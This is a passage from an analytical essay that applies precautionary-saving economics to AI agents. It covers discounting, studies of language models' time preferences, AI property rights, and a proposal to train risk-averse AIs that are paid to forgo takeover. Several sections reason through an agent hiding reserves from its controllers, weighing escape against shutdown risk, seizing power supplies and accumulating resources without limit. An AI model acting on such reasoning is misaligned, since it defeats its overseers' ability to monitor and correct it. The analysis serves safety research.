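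An AI agent would earn the same R as the household on a bank deposit, but it might earn more on compute. Suppose a server costs 100, earns 60 a year after paying for power, and sells for 55 at the end of the year because newer chips have come out. Its R is 1.15. If the resale price falls to 40, R is 1 and βR is back to 0.90 (own arithmetic). An agent that can copy itself might earn far more on the first few copies if each brings in more than it costs to run. The return on research is harder to estimate, since one discovery may raise the return on everything else the agent owns and the next ten projects may yield nothing.

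The relevant return in each case is the return on the next unit. The tenth copy may find plenty of paid work while the ten-thousandth finds none. In Tannira and Bettencourt's continuous-time version of the saving problem, a stock k grows by h(k) minus consumption, and the return on a further unit is the slope h′(k). Consumption stays level only if that slope equals the discount rate. For h(k) = 2√k the slope is 1/√k, so an agent with β = 0.90 would settle at a stock of about 90, and one with β = 0.98 at about 2,450 (own arithmetic). Diminishing returns help produce a stopping point here only because they lower the return to a level at which the agent is impatient. They cannot do so if the agent can always put its surplus into an outside investment with a steady return above its discount rate. An agent that is small compared with the market may be in that position for a long time.

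A short boom in returns has a less lasting effect on saving than a permanently high return. Suppose an agent with β = 0.90 can earn 50 per cent a year for five years and 4 per cent afterwards. During the boom it has a strong reason to save, since one unit kept for all five years grows to 7.6 (own arithmetic). Once the boom ends, its old wealth target applies again and it slowly runs down the excess. If the same agent could earn 15 per cent permanently, it would have no target. In the first few years, though, an observer might well find the agent in the boom more alarming.

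Booms can also recur. Ma and Toda (2021), in *A Theory of the Saving Rate of the Rich*, replace βR with a number that accounts for how often conditions change. They multiply the probability of each change by the average βR it brings, arrange the results in a matrix and take the largest absolute eigenvalue. This number, like βR in the simple case, must be below 1. Suppose β is 0.90, R is 1.5 in a boom and 1.04 otherwise, and a boom starts in one normal year out of twenty. If booms last two years on average, the number is 0.99 and the agent still meets the impatience condition. If they last four years, the number rises to 1.09 and the agent fails the condition (own arithmetic).

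Meeting the condition is less reassuring when returns are risky. Ma and Toda prove that a saver with CRRA utility may then consume a share of its wealth that falls toward zero as it grows very rich. Suppose β = 0.90, the coefficient of risk aversion is 4, and the only investment returns 1.5 or 0.7 with equal probability. The average return is 1.1, so βR averages 0.99. Yet the share still falls toward zero, because it does so whenever the average of βR^(1−4) is at least 1, and here that average is about 1.4 (own arithmetic). The saver fears a run of bad years that would shrink its capital, so it holds on to almost everything. In a model they fitted to the American economy, the share fell toward zero once risk aversion was above about 3.

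### When waiting costs nothing on balance

Chamberlain and Wilson (2000) showed that consumption grows without limit when βR is above 1, even if income is random. When βR is exactly 1, consumption also grows without limit, with probability one, provided that income never becomes too predictable. If income is perfectly predictable and βR = 1, the saver can keep its consumption constant.

The case of βR = 1 is more surprising. Under the Euler equation, this year's marginal utility then equals next year's expected marginal utility, or exceeds it if the saver would like to borrow and can't. Since marginal utility is never negative and never rises on average, it must settle at some level. That level can't be positive, because consumption would then become constant, and a long enough run of bad years would exhaust any finite reserve, while a run of good years would leave resources unused. Marginal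 utility therefore settles at zero, so if the saver always wants more, its consumption and the reserve that pays for it grow without limit.

The argument requires a saver with no last period, a stable discount factor, and a return that does not fall as the saver gets richer. The saver must also always benefit from consuming more. An agent that can use at most 10 units a year has a marginal utility of zero at 10, so its marginal utility can settle at zero without the agent growing any richer. The theorem also doesn't specify how fast wealth grows, and an agent with βR equal to 1 might take centuries to become conspicuously rich.

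### Objectives with no discounting

Some objectives give all dates equal weight. The sum of rewards over an endless future is usually infinite for any decent plan, so it can't rank those plans. Researchers who train agents for continuing tasks sometimes use the long-run average instead, which is the value that total reward divided by the number of steps approaches as the number of steps grows.

If an agent's objective is the long-run average number of clips it makes per year, a finite delay does not lower that average. An agent that makes nothing for a million years and then 10 clips a year forever has the same average, 10, as one that makes 10 a year from today. The agent therefore has no reason to stop saving while its resources grow, just as it would have none if its objective were to make as many clips as possible in total.

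An upper limit on useful output changes this less than we might expect. A patient agent that can use only 10 units a year needs a reserve of 250, but it doesn't mind getting there late, so it is indifferent between stopping at 250 and stopping at 25,000. Even the slightest chance that a bigger reserve would permanently protect its output makes it prefer 25,000. An impatient agent would weigh that chance against years of lost output.

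### Plans to spend later

In the saving model, each extra year of delay reduces value by the same proportion, which economists call exponential discounting. People often behave as if they discounted hyperbolically, giving a reward t years away a weight of 1/(1 + kt). An extra year of delay then reduces the reward's weight much more if it starts now than if it starts in a decade.

Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 0.2, an agent that can spend 100 units in year 10 or 115 in year 11 values these options today at 33.3 and 35.9, so it plans to wait. In year 10, it values them at 100 and 95.8, so it spends the 100 units immediately (own arithmetic). Its preference reverses only because time has passed, which can't happen with exponential discounting.

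A hyperbolic agent's plans are therefore poor evidence of what it will do, and they don't set a safe limit on its reserve. If the agent values each unit equally and saves one at 4 per cent interest for t years, the unit's value as seen from today is 1.04^t/(1 + 0.2t). This falls to 0.44 after 20 years, but it passes 1 again after about 69 years and then rises without limit (own arithmetic). For the agent with β = 0.90, every extra year of waiting makes the unit worth less. A hyperbolic agent that foresaw its own change of mind might lock its resources away from itself, which may be easier for software than for people.

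### What language models choose

To measure the time preferences of language models, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. For each delay they estimated the later sum that a model valued as highly as the $1,000, then fitted curves to the results. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, a hyperbola followed the data closely and an exponential curve did not. The hyperbola also fitted better as models got larger. They concluded that larger models place considerable weight on future value. But a hyperbola can be very steep at first even though it flattens out at long delays, so the shape alone doesn't show how patient a model is. They also excluded models from the main analysis if their answers were too inconsistent to give a curve.

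In most later measurements, the models look more patient than people. Erdem and Pobbathi Ashok (2025), in *Artificial Finance*, asked seven models how much money in one year, and in ten years, would be as good as $100 today. The median answers were $105 and $259, and the ten-year figure implies a discount rate of about 10 per cent a year. The medians for those models and 53 countries together were $200 and $1,000, and the ten-year figure implies about 26 per cent a year (own arithmetic). The paper also reports that several models had a yearly discount factor above 1, as if they preferred to wait. This does not fit its summary figures, because no model's typical answer was above $110 for one year or below $150 for ten, which by the paper's formula puts the discount factor below 1.

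Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used a standard 27-choice questionnaire and found discount rates three to eight times lower than people's. By contrast, a 2024 study by Goli and Singh, cited in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), found that language models were less patient than people. The two studies used different models and questions, so the difference in their results need not be a trend.

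Such answers probably don't measure β. Someone who can borrow and lend should take whichever sum is worth more at the market interest rate, however impatient they are, then borrow or lend to spend it when they like. A preference for $1,000 now may reflect a view about inflation, or about whether the payer will still be around in five years. A language model may also just give the answer that seems sensible for a person.

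Models' answers are also often inconsistent. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) plotted how often models chose the later sum against the delay and the extra money on offer. Under any normal form of discounting, choices would change steadily with both, but for most models, including several trained to reason at length, they did not change steadily with either. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, with a deadline for receiving the money. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the $20,000 would arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, the small model they studied most closely, still chose the larger sum about half the time, and its choice depended largely on the order of the options. Only leading commercial models chose correctly in 95 to 100 per cent of cases, and some of the smaller ones relied on a rule of thumb that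 failed at longer horizons.

Small changes to a model or its instructions can make it much more or less patient. Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, asked Qwen3-32B which of two offers a user should take, one paying sooner and the other later. On average over delays from an hour to ten years, the later sum had to be 2.7 times as large before the model recommended waiting. They then added a vector to the model's internal activations, which they derived from the difference between short-term and long-term answers to other questions. With the strongest push they tried toward the short term, the later sum had to be 8.3 times as large, and with the strongest push toward the long term, only 1.1 times. Pushes this strong risk disturbing the model in other ways.

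A prompt can have a similar effect. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-Reasoner chose later rewards when the instructions encouraged them to think of the future. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) reports a version of the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one sweet now or get two by waiting. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite waited to the end in 76 per cent of 19,200 runs. When the prompt told it to play a child instead of an adult, its odds of giving in at each step were 66 times as high. The minutes passed only in the text, so the model lost nothing by waiting, and it was probably imitating what it had learned about children.

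None of these studies followed a model that controlled real resources over a long period. Evidence on other kinds of preference suggests that a model's stated choices are a weak guide to its behaviour. When Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option they had ranked highest in earlier choices a little over 60 per cent of the time. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, told seven models that good work would lead to an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. The rankings were consistent enough to predict 94 per cent of further choices, but judges who did not know which outcome the model had been promised preferred the work done for the high-ranked one only 51 per cent of the time. When the researchers simply urged the models to do well, the judges preferred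 that work 77 per cent of the time.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that preferences measured in dedicated tests did not consistently explain how models acted in strategic settings. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) caution that a model's answers about lotteries may not predict what it does as an agent. The studies on money therefore provide little basis for assigning any β to an AI agent.

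### Whether patient agents end up with most of the wealth

According to an old argument, if AI agents differed widely in patience, the average would matter little because the most patient would come to own nearly everything. In 1980 the economist Robert Becker analyzed an economy without risk in which households have different discount factors and cannot borrow against future wages. In its steady state, the most patient household owns all the capital and the rest live on their wages. The most patient household keeps saving as long as its βR is above 1, and its saving drives the return down until its βR equals 1. At that return, every other household is impatient and runs down whatever it owns.

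With uninsured risk, the others would keep a buffer. If the most patient saver has a β of 0.97, the return settles at or a little below 1.031. At 1.031, the baseline household with β = 0.90 still has a target of about 8.4 years of income (own arithmetic). Toda notes that in a standard stationary economy where everyone has the same β, markets can clear only if βR is at most 1. This result does not rule out endless accumulation by a newcomer that is more patient than everyone else.

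Lawrence Blume and David Easley extended the argument to risky economies in 2006. They assumed that people can trade claims on every possible event and that total resources stay within bounds. Under these assumptions, if everyone's beliefs are equally accurate, less patient people's consumption shrinks toward zero, whatever their attitude to risk. A less patient person with more accurate beliefs can avoid this outcome, and the result can also fail if people can't trade claims on every event.

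The more patient party's consumption grows slowly relative to the other's. With ρ = 2 and annual discount factors of 0.97 and 0.90, the ratio takes about 61 years to grow tenfold (own arithmetic). Over a few years, a difference in returns would matter much more than a difference in patience.

By the same logic, agents that have nothing to consume, such as the trading agent scored only on its final balance, have an advantage. If a household with β = 0.97 lived on savings that earned a steady 4 per cent, its wealth would grow by about 0.4 per cent a year, while the wealth of an agent that consumed nothing would grow by the full 4 per cent. After a century the household would have about 1.5 times its original wealth and the agent about 50 times (own arithmetic).

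All of this assumes that agents own what they save and can keep it. A company that runs an AI agent can take back its unspent budget at the end of the quarter, and it decides how many copies to run based on how useful they are, so the agent may gain nothing by being good at saving. Selection for patience would become a concern if agents held property in their own name, or if their owners let the most profitable ones reinvest their earnings for years.

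## Which risks an AI agent could not insure against

An impatient household that is fully insured against losing its income would hold no reserve. The size of an AI agent's reserve would therefore depend partly on which losses it faces and whether anyone else would cover them.

### An agent's income and the shocks to it

Most AI agents get their income from whoever runs them. A company allots an agent computing time, a spending budget and permission to use certain tools and data. An agent that sells services also needs customers, and one that runs its own machines needs energy.

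Some kinds of income are easier to store than others. An agent can save money, but it usually can't save an unused hour on a rented server. Permissions don't accumulate either, since an agent that doesn't use a database today can't use it twice as much tomorrow.

A reserve helps only if it can replace what the agent has lost. Money can replace a computing allocation if someone will sell the agent computing time, but it can't replace a revoked permission unless someone else sells the same access. To guard against losing a permission, the agent would want a second password or its own copy of the data, which its operators would probably find more alarming than saved money.

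| Shock | Example | Counterpart in the saving model | Possible insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary outage | A data center loses power for a day | One bad year | Backups, or a provider's guarantee |
| Lasting partial loss | The operator halves the agent's computing allocation for good | A permanently lower wage | A long-term supply contract, or other customers |
| Lasting total loss | Every supplier withdraws access | Losing all income for good | None, if one decision binds every supplier |
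| Price change | Computing time doubles in price | Lower real income and a poor return on money | Buying computing time in advance |
| Error in the agent's own model | The agent underestimates its chance of losing access | The wrong value of q | Almost none |

Outages are the most ordinary reason for an agent to hold a reserve. But if its allocation halved for good, an impatient agent would mostly adjust to the smaller allocation, as the consumers in Deaton's model do when their wages fall permanently.

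Price changes affect an agent's savings as well as its income. If the price of computing time doubles, an agent that saved money can buy half as much as it planned, while an agent that paid in advance loses nothing.

An error in the agent's model makes it hold the wrong reserve. The baseline household, whose true risk of losing its income is 2 per cent a year, aims to save 8.9 years of income. It would aim for only 2.6 years if it believed the risk was 0.2 per cent, and about 23 if it believed the risk was 20 per cent (own arithmetic). Insurance does little to help, because a contract has to name the event it covers, and the agent doesn't know what it has overlooked.

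### What copies and backups can pool

An AI agent can insure itself against some losses more cheaply than a household can. If a server has a 5 per cent chance of failing in any month, three servers that fail independently will all fail in the same month about once in 8,000 months (own arithmetic). An agent with a copy of itself on each server hardly needs a reserve against hardware failure.

Copies can also pool their earnings, provided each cares about the total. If the incomes of a hundred copies vary independently, their average varies a tenth as much as a single income. But if every pair of incomes has a correlation of 0.2, the average still varies 46 per cent as much, and adding more copies cannot bring this below about 45 per cent (own arithmetic).

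Copies of one model make the same mistakes, so a developer who finds a dangerous fault in one has a reason to withdraw them all. If there is a 2 per cent chance each year that the developer does so, a thousand copies still face a 2 per cent chance of losing everything together. Copies outside the developer's control would lower that risk, but making them could itself prompt the withdrawal.

### Contracts and property

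Someone outside the group of copies could insure against a loss that affects all the copies at once. For example, a second cloud provider might promise, for a yearly fee, to supply computing time if the first withdraws. This would work only if the agent could enforce the promise and keep what it received, and if the provider believed the agent would pay.

None of this holds today. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) points out that AI systems can't make enforceable contracts and that an AI's owner may take whatever it earns. A company can insure against an outage of its agent, but the payout goes to the company, which may buy a different agent. Salib, a legal scholar, and Goldstein, a philosopher, propose that AIs with human-level abilities should have the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm.

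Their reason is human safety. They model people and an AI with conflicting goals as two players who can attack or leave each other alone. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each player therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

Salib and Goldstein argue that a right not to be deleted would not reliably change this. A company could keep the old model but give nearly all of the company's computers to a successor. In precautionary-saving terms, the agent would survive without an income. People would also have to give something up whenever they honored such a right, so the AI has reason to doubt that they would.

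Contracts benefit both sides. In the model, each small trade brings each player 3, and the players can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 trades, each has gained more than the 5,000 it could get by attacking alone.

However, the payoffs do not guarantee peace, because a player that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing otherwise. The model also leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed, but this holds only for very patient players. If each trade counts 0.999 times as much as the one before, even endless trade is worth only 3/(1 − 0.999), or 3,000. For an agent with β = 0.90 a year, trading daily for ever is worth about 10,400 and trading weekly about 1,500 (own arithmetic). So the impatience that limits an agent's reserve also makes it less willing to keep the peace for the sake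 of future trade.

Salib and Goldstein concede that their argument fails if people have nothing to offer. Their example is an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible. If it is short of computer chips, it gains by hiring people to maintain its servers, even if it could do the work better itself, because that frees its chips for finding primes. But if it is short of energy, it would do better to seize the power supply, because feeding and housing people uses energy.

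Another argument for property rights, made in *The case for AI property rights*, is that AIs benefiting from property law have reason not to undermine it, because a system that expropriates people might later expropriate AIs. This could restrain an AI that depends on the courts, but not one strong enough to protect its own holdings. *Consider granting AIs freedom* is sympathetic to legal rights for AIs but says that granting them in response to signs of misalignment appears risky.

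Contracts also can't cover the largest risk, which is that people and AIs destroy each other. Salib and Goldstein note that a pact against this would be unenforceable, because a breach might leave no court to sue in. A similar but smaller problem arises if a government orders every provider to cut off an agent, since the provider that promised to step in must obey too. Reputation can replace enforcement for small sums. Forethought argues that people can credibly promise AIs small payments because these are cheap and a record of paying them is easy to build. But insurance pays out rarely and in large amounts, so a record of small payments is weak evidence that the insurer would pay a large claim.

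Property rights would let an agent buy insurance, which reduces its need for a reserve, but they would also make the reserve safer to hold, which encourages it to save more. If there is a probability q each year that someone seizes the whole reserve, a unit saved survives to the next year with probability 1 − q, so the impatience condition becomes β(1 − q)R < 1. Under secure ownership, an agent with β = 0.97 and R = 1.04 has a βR of about 1.009 and would accumulate without limit. A 2 per cent yearly risk of seizure lowers the figure to 0.989, which gives the agent a reason to stop (own arithmetic).

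### When the reserve changes the risk

The household's savings do not affect its chance of losing its job. An AI agent may differ most from the household in this respect, because its reserve could raise or lower its chance of a loss.

A reserve could protect the agent by paying for a second supplier or better security. It could also deter the agent's controllers from cutting the agent off, if they know that the agent could carry on for years without them. But operators who discover an unexplained stock of computing power or passwords may shut the agent down. Wealth has provoked attacks on people too. Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which targeted rich merchants because its victims had to surrender everything they owned.

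To see how this affects the target, let the yearly risk q depend on the reserve a. Keeping one more unit then brings the agent

βR · E[u′(c′)] − β · q′(a) · L,

where q′(a) is the change in risk caused by that unit, and L is how much better off the agent is if it keeps its income than if it loses it. The first term is the household's usual gain from saving. At the household's target, it exactly equals the marginal utility of consuming the unit now, so the second term decides which way the target moves. If a larger reserve lowers the risk, q′(a) is negative, saving gains a second benefit, and the target rises. If a larger reserve raises the risk, the target falls.

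Suppose the baseline household faces a risk of 2 per cent at the old target of 8.9 years of income. If each additional year of income in reserve lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, the target rises to about 10.3 years. If each additional year raises the risk by the same amount, the target falls to about 7.1 years (own arithmetic).

Suspicion can still lead to a larger reserve. If the risk is 2 per cent with no reserve and rises by 0.1 points for every year of income saved, the target is about 9.6, up from the original 8.9. The agent knows that saving makes it less safe, but its income is so insecure that it saves more anyway. With a fixed risk at the same level, the target would be about 10.9 (own arithmetic).

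A clear rule might work better than general suspicion. If the controllers reliably cut off any agent that holds more than five years of income, and otherwise leave it alone, the baseline agent has good reason to stay just below that limit. It also has good reason to hide any excess, so the rule's effectiveness depends on how well the controllers can see the whole reserve.

The effect on shutdown risk may also reverse as the reserve grows. A small reserve might go unnoticed, a medium one might provoke a shutdown, and a very large one might make a shutdown impossible. An agent facing these risks could have a modest target and still prefer a reserve far above the dangerous range if it could build one quickly.

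### Rivals and threats

In a contest, the value of another unit of resources depends on how much the rival holds, whereas a household's savings buy the same goods however much its neighbors have saved. If an agent with *a* units faces a rival with 100, and its chance of winning is *a*⁴/(*a*⁴ + 100⁴), its first 50 units give it a 6 per cent chance. The next 50 add 44 percentage points, the third 50 add 34 and the fourth 50 add only 11 (own arithmetic). Over part of the range, each unit makes the next one more valuable, so an agent with little may have a strong reason to catch up.

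If the rival doubles its holdings, the agent must double its own to keep the same chance of winning. Each side can therefore push the other to acquire more than it would want alone.

Rivalry alone doesn't make acquisition unlimited when the prize is finite and resources cost something. Suppose two agents compete for a prize worth V to each, each unit they acquire costs 1, and their chances of winning are proportional to their holdings. If the rival holds y, an agent that holds x gains V·y/(x + y)² from one more unit. It stops acquiring when that gain equals the cost of 1. If both stop at the same level, each holds V/4. If their chances are instead proportional to the squares of their holdings, each acquires V/2, and together they spend as much as the prize is worth (own arithmetic). But if the prize is control over all future resources, even V/4 could be enormous.

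Threats pose a related problem for Forethought's proposal to train AIs that value additional resources less the more they already have. Such an AI would care a lot about not losing everything. An adversary could order it to help with a takeover, threaten to destroy its data centers if it refuses, and promise to protect it if the takeover succeeds. The AI would gain little from extra wealth, but it might obey to stay safe.

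One could reply that the developers can make a similar threat more credibly. They can watch the AI closely and stop paying it if it helps the adversary, while the adversary may not be able to tell whether the AI obeyed. The message might also be a test. But this reply depends on good monitoring. Suppose refusing carries a 5 per cent risk that the adversary strikes and a 1 per cent risk that the developers stop paying by mistake. If obeying lowers the first risk to 1 per cent but gives the developers a 50 per cent chance of finding out, the AI is much safer refusing. If the chance of their finding out is only 2 per cent, it is safer obeying (own arithmetic).

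The developers are also a source of risk to the AI. If there is a 2 per cent chance each year that they withdraw everything, through error or a change of policy, the chance that they do so within 18 years is about 30 per cent. An AI that looked that far ahead might prefer to escape if escape carried a one-off 25 per cent chance of failure. But an AI that receives $5 a day and cares almost entirely about its next $300 will have earned that in 60 days, during which the risk of withdrawal is only about 0.3 per cent (own arithmetic), so escaping is far more dangerous for it than staying. This holds only if the AI continues to care almost entirely about its next $300 however much it already has.

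The argument is weakest in winner-take-all situations. If the AI could prevent the outcome it fears most only by winning a war, resources are almost worthless to it until it has enough for a real chance of winning, when they suddenly become very valuable. If smaller amounts could also reduce the damage, they are valuable from the start, and the AI has less reason to gamble on reaching that threshold.

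### Caution and recklessness near ruin

A household that has almost run out of savings becomes very careful, but an AI agent in the same position might become reckless. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a "survival bandit", a decision problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among risky actions and has to stop if its budget runs out.

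Each action changes the agent's budget by a gain or loss whose probability is known. The agent has a fixed number of steps and tries to maximise its total reward. If a loss is larger than the remaining budget, the agent loses only what it has left, just as the owner of a limited company doesn't pay the company's remaining debts. Its total reward therefore equals its final budget minus its starting budget. The agent doesn't consume anything, so the model can't give a target reserve, but it shows how the size of a reserve affects risk-taking.

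Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that an agent with a large enough budget chooses the action with the highest average reward. The budget it needs shrinks as the end approaches, because fewer losses can still occur.

An agent with a small budget and many steps left tends to be cautious. It takes the action most likely to keep it going if that action raises its chance of survival enough relative to the reward it gives up. One theorem gives a condition of this kind for surviving the next step, and another gives one for surviving to the end. Under both conditions, caution is more likely when a long future is at stake.

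The agent can become reckless when it has a small budget and few steps left. It compares actions by their possible gains and ignores how large the losses could be, because it will not bear most of them.

In one example, an AI assistant's budget is the user's satisfaction, and the conversation ends if this reaches zero. Asking the user for more detail always adds 1. A moderate answer adds 10 in 90 per cent of cases and otherwise subtracts 20, an average gain of 7. A very detailed answer adds 10 in 95 per cent of cases and otherwise subtracts 100, an average gain of 4.5. With satisfaction at 10 and one step left, the assistant can't lose more than 10, so its average gains from the three options are 1, 8 and 9. It chooses the very detailed answer, although the moderate one is better for the user.

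Jarne Ornia and colleagues computed the best policy for this example, for a problem with ten randomly generated actions, and for a gambling game. In the first two, when few steps remained, agents with small budgets earned more than the ordinary best action gives on average, because they escaped part of their losses. When many steps remained, they earned less, because they had to play safe. Both differences shrank as budgets grew. In the gambling game, the safe choice also had the higher average reward, so the agent did not give up any average reward by being cautious.

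Raising the penalty for the worst outcome would not make the assistant more careful, because it already cannot lose more than its budget. The person who set the task may have to bear the rest of the harm. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that a larger reward for a safer action can steer the agent away from the bad outcome, provided the safer action shares no outcomes with the dangerous one. A longer horizon also helps, because the agent then has more to lose by stopping. Their results assume a single resource, known probabilities and an agent that calculates perfectly.

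They also tried the gambling game on five language models. Each started with $1 and could take a guaranteed $1 or toss a coin to win or lose $10. With three rounds, gambling first gives an average final budget of $6.88, against $6.50 for playing safe first. The three reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, gambled when prompted to think for as long as they needed, and played safe when prompted to answer quickly. The two other models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, played safe. With ten rounds, all five models played safe.

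Jarne Ornia and colleagues present this as a qualitative check and claim no statistical significance. Some of the correct choices also came from faulty reasoning. In the ten-round game, Gemini 2.5 Pro counted a last-round loss as a full $10 even for a player with less than $10, though in the three-round game it had correctly limited the loss to what the player had.

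## Risk aversion, prudence and the proposal to train risk-averse AIs

Developers may be able to choose an AI agent's attitude to risk. In a June 2026 paper for Forethought, the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training AIs to be risk-averse in resources, in case some are misaligned and pursue goals their developers did not intend. Developers would also pay the AIs, so that a misaligned one would have something to lose by rebelling.

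Offering a risk-neutral AI enough to dissuade it from attempting a takeover would be ruinous. Suppose an AI values every unit of resources equally and thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe. Even if it trusted its developers completely, they would have to offer it more than half of the universe's resources. If it thought there was only a 51 per cent chance that they would keep their promise, they would have to offer about 98 per cent (own arithmetic).

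### How a small payment can outweigh a takeover

Forethought suggests aiming for this utility function:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw).

Here w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future payments, and α sets how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as w grows. Utility is 0 when the AI has nothing and approaches 1 as it gets richer. At α = 0.01, the paper's main example, each additional $69 halves the value of the next dollar (own arithmetic).

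Suppose a rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of success. Success brings almost unlimited wealth and failure leaves the AI with nothing, so the expected utility of rebelling is 0.5. If the AI cooperates, its developers promise it x dollars, and it thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that they will pay. It prefers to cooperate if

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5.

This means that e^(−0.01x) must be below 1/51, so x must be above 100 × ln 51, or about 393. Forethought gives about $394. If the AI discounts future payments at 10 per cent a year, a permanent wage of about 10 cents a day is worth that much.

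More generally, if p is the chance of payment and s the chance of a successful rebellion, the offer has to exceed

(1/α) × ln[p/(p − s)].

| Chance of successful rebellion | Chance of payment | Offer needed at α = 0.01 | Offer needed at α = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | $81 | $0.81 million |
| 50% | 51% | $393 | $3.93 million |
| 50% | 50.1% | $622 | $6.2 million |
| 90% | 95% | $294 | $2.9 million |
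| 90% | 90% or less | No offer is enough | No offer is enough |

(own arithmetic)

The size of the prize hardly matters, because utility can't rise above 1, so the AI's choice depends mostly on whether it thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion.

The AI in the right-hand column is almost risk-neutral about small sums. It values a 50 per cent chance of $2,001 about as highly as a sure $1,000. Forethought puts the offer this AI would need in the main example at about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, and argues that developers could afford this if a day of the AI's work were worth much more.

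A very high α would cause a different problem. Suppose an AI can either cooperate for a 51 per cent chance of $394 or try to steal $10, with a 99 per cent chance of success. At α = 0.01 it cooperates, but above about 0.07 it tries to steal the $10 (own arithmetic).

### Why constant absolute risk aversion

An AI with this utility function has constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), so its choices between gambles don't depend on how much it already owns. At α = 0.01, it prefers a sure $40 to a 50 per cent chance of $100, whether it has $10 or $1 million. An agent with CRRA utility and ρ = 2 would also take the $40 if it had $10, but if it had $1,000 it would take the gamble (own arithmetic). Forethought prefers CARA partly because paid AIs will get richer, and developers don't want that wealth to make them more willing to gamble on a rebellion.

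CARA also makes training easier, because developers can tell whether an AI has chosen correctly between two gambles without knowing what it owns, what it expects to earn, or whether it counts its copies' money as its own. Only CARA and risk-neutral agents always rank gambles the same way regardless of independent background risks.

Another advantage of CARA utility is that it has an upper limit. If the AI's utility had no upper limit, a large enough prize could tempt it to rebel no matter what its developers offered. But CRRA utility also has an upper limit if ρ is above 1, so this doesn't rule out CRRA.

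A sophisticated AI might still decide, on reflection, to stop preferring a 51 per cent chance of $394 to a 50 per cent chance of the universe. Forethought concedes that this preference looks unwise, but argues that it is stable. CARA agents satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, so nobody can exploit them through a series of trades that each look acceptable. A CARA agent that refuses one gamble also refuses any number of independent copies of it, whereas many other risk-averse agents would accept a long series of gambles that they would refuse individually. This matters because thousands of copies of an AI might face the same choice.

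### A CARA saver has no target reserve

The features that make CARA utility attractive for choosing between gambles are a drawback for saving. A household with CRRA utility can settle at a target reserve because its precautionary motive weakens as it gets richer. With CARA utility over consumption, Kimball's measure of prudence is α at every level of consumption. In a 1990 model by the economist Ricardo Caballero, households with CARA utility therefore save the same extra amount against income risk however wealthy they are.

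When households are impatient (βR below 1), a CRRA household plans to cut its consumption by a fixed percentage each year, while a CARA household plans to cut it by a fixed amount. With β = 0.90 and R = 1.04, a CRRA household with ρ = 2 and a CARA household with α = 2 would each plan to cut consumption of 1 by about 0.033 in a year. If they consumed 100, the CRRA household would plan to cut 3.3 and the CARA household still only 0.033 (own arithmetic). So getting richer neither weakens the CARA household's precautionary motive nor increases the amount its impatience leads it to cut.

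If income y varies independently from year to year around an average ȳ, the household's savings change each year by an average of

[ln E(e^(−κ(y − ȳ))) − ln(1/(βR))] / [α(R − 1)], where κ = α(R − 1)/R.

The first term in the numerator comes from precaution and the second from impatience. Savings don't appear in the formula, so the household doesn't settle at any particular level of savings.

For example, suppose income is equally likely to be 0 or 2, α is 2 and interest is 4 per cent. Precaution adds about 0.037 to the household's savings each year. At β = 0.96, impatience subtracts 0.020, so on average the household saves 0.017 a year for ever. At β = 0.95, impatience subtracts 0.151, so the household runs down its savings and then goes ever deeper into debt (own arithmetic). This version of the model allows unlimited borrowing and even negative consumption. If the household can't borrow,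 it ends up with a small buffer at β = 0.95 but still accumulates without limit at β = 0.96.

In both cases βR is below 1, which was enough to keep a CRRA household's wealth finite. Jack Schechtman and Vera Escudero showed in 1977 that wealth stays bounded when βR is below 1, provided that income is bounded and relative risk aversion stays bounded as consumption grows. A CARA household doesn't meet the second condition, because its relative risk aversion is αc, which rises without limit as consumption c grows.

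In *Caballero Meets Bewley* (2003), Neng Wang studied an economy of CARA households. If they want to save more in total than the economy can absorb, the interest rate falls until their impatience offsets their precautionary motive. In the example with β = 0.96, this happens at an interest rate of about 3.88 per cent (own arithmetic). The average household then stops accumulating, but each household's savings still drift up or down with its luck.

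But unlimited accumulation can be very slow. The household that saves 0.017 of a year's income each year needs about 60 years to save one year's income (own arithmetic), and it doesn't save faster as it gets richer. By contrast, a CRRA saver's wealth can grow by a constant percentage each year if βR is above 1.

### Utility over wealth and utility over consumption

These results don't apply directly to Forethought's proposal, because the proposal defines utility over total wealth, whereas the saving model defines it over consumption in each period. The proposal's main definition of wealth is net worth plus future payments, so spending lowers utility. In its formula for payments during training, wealth is everything the AI has received, including what it has spent. Neither definition determines when the AI would spend its money.

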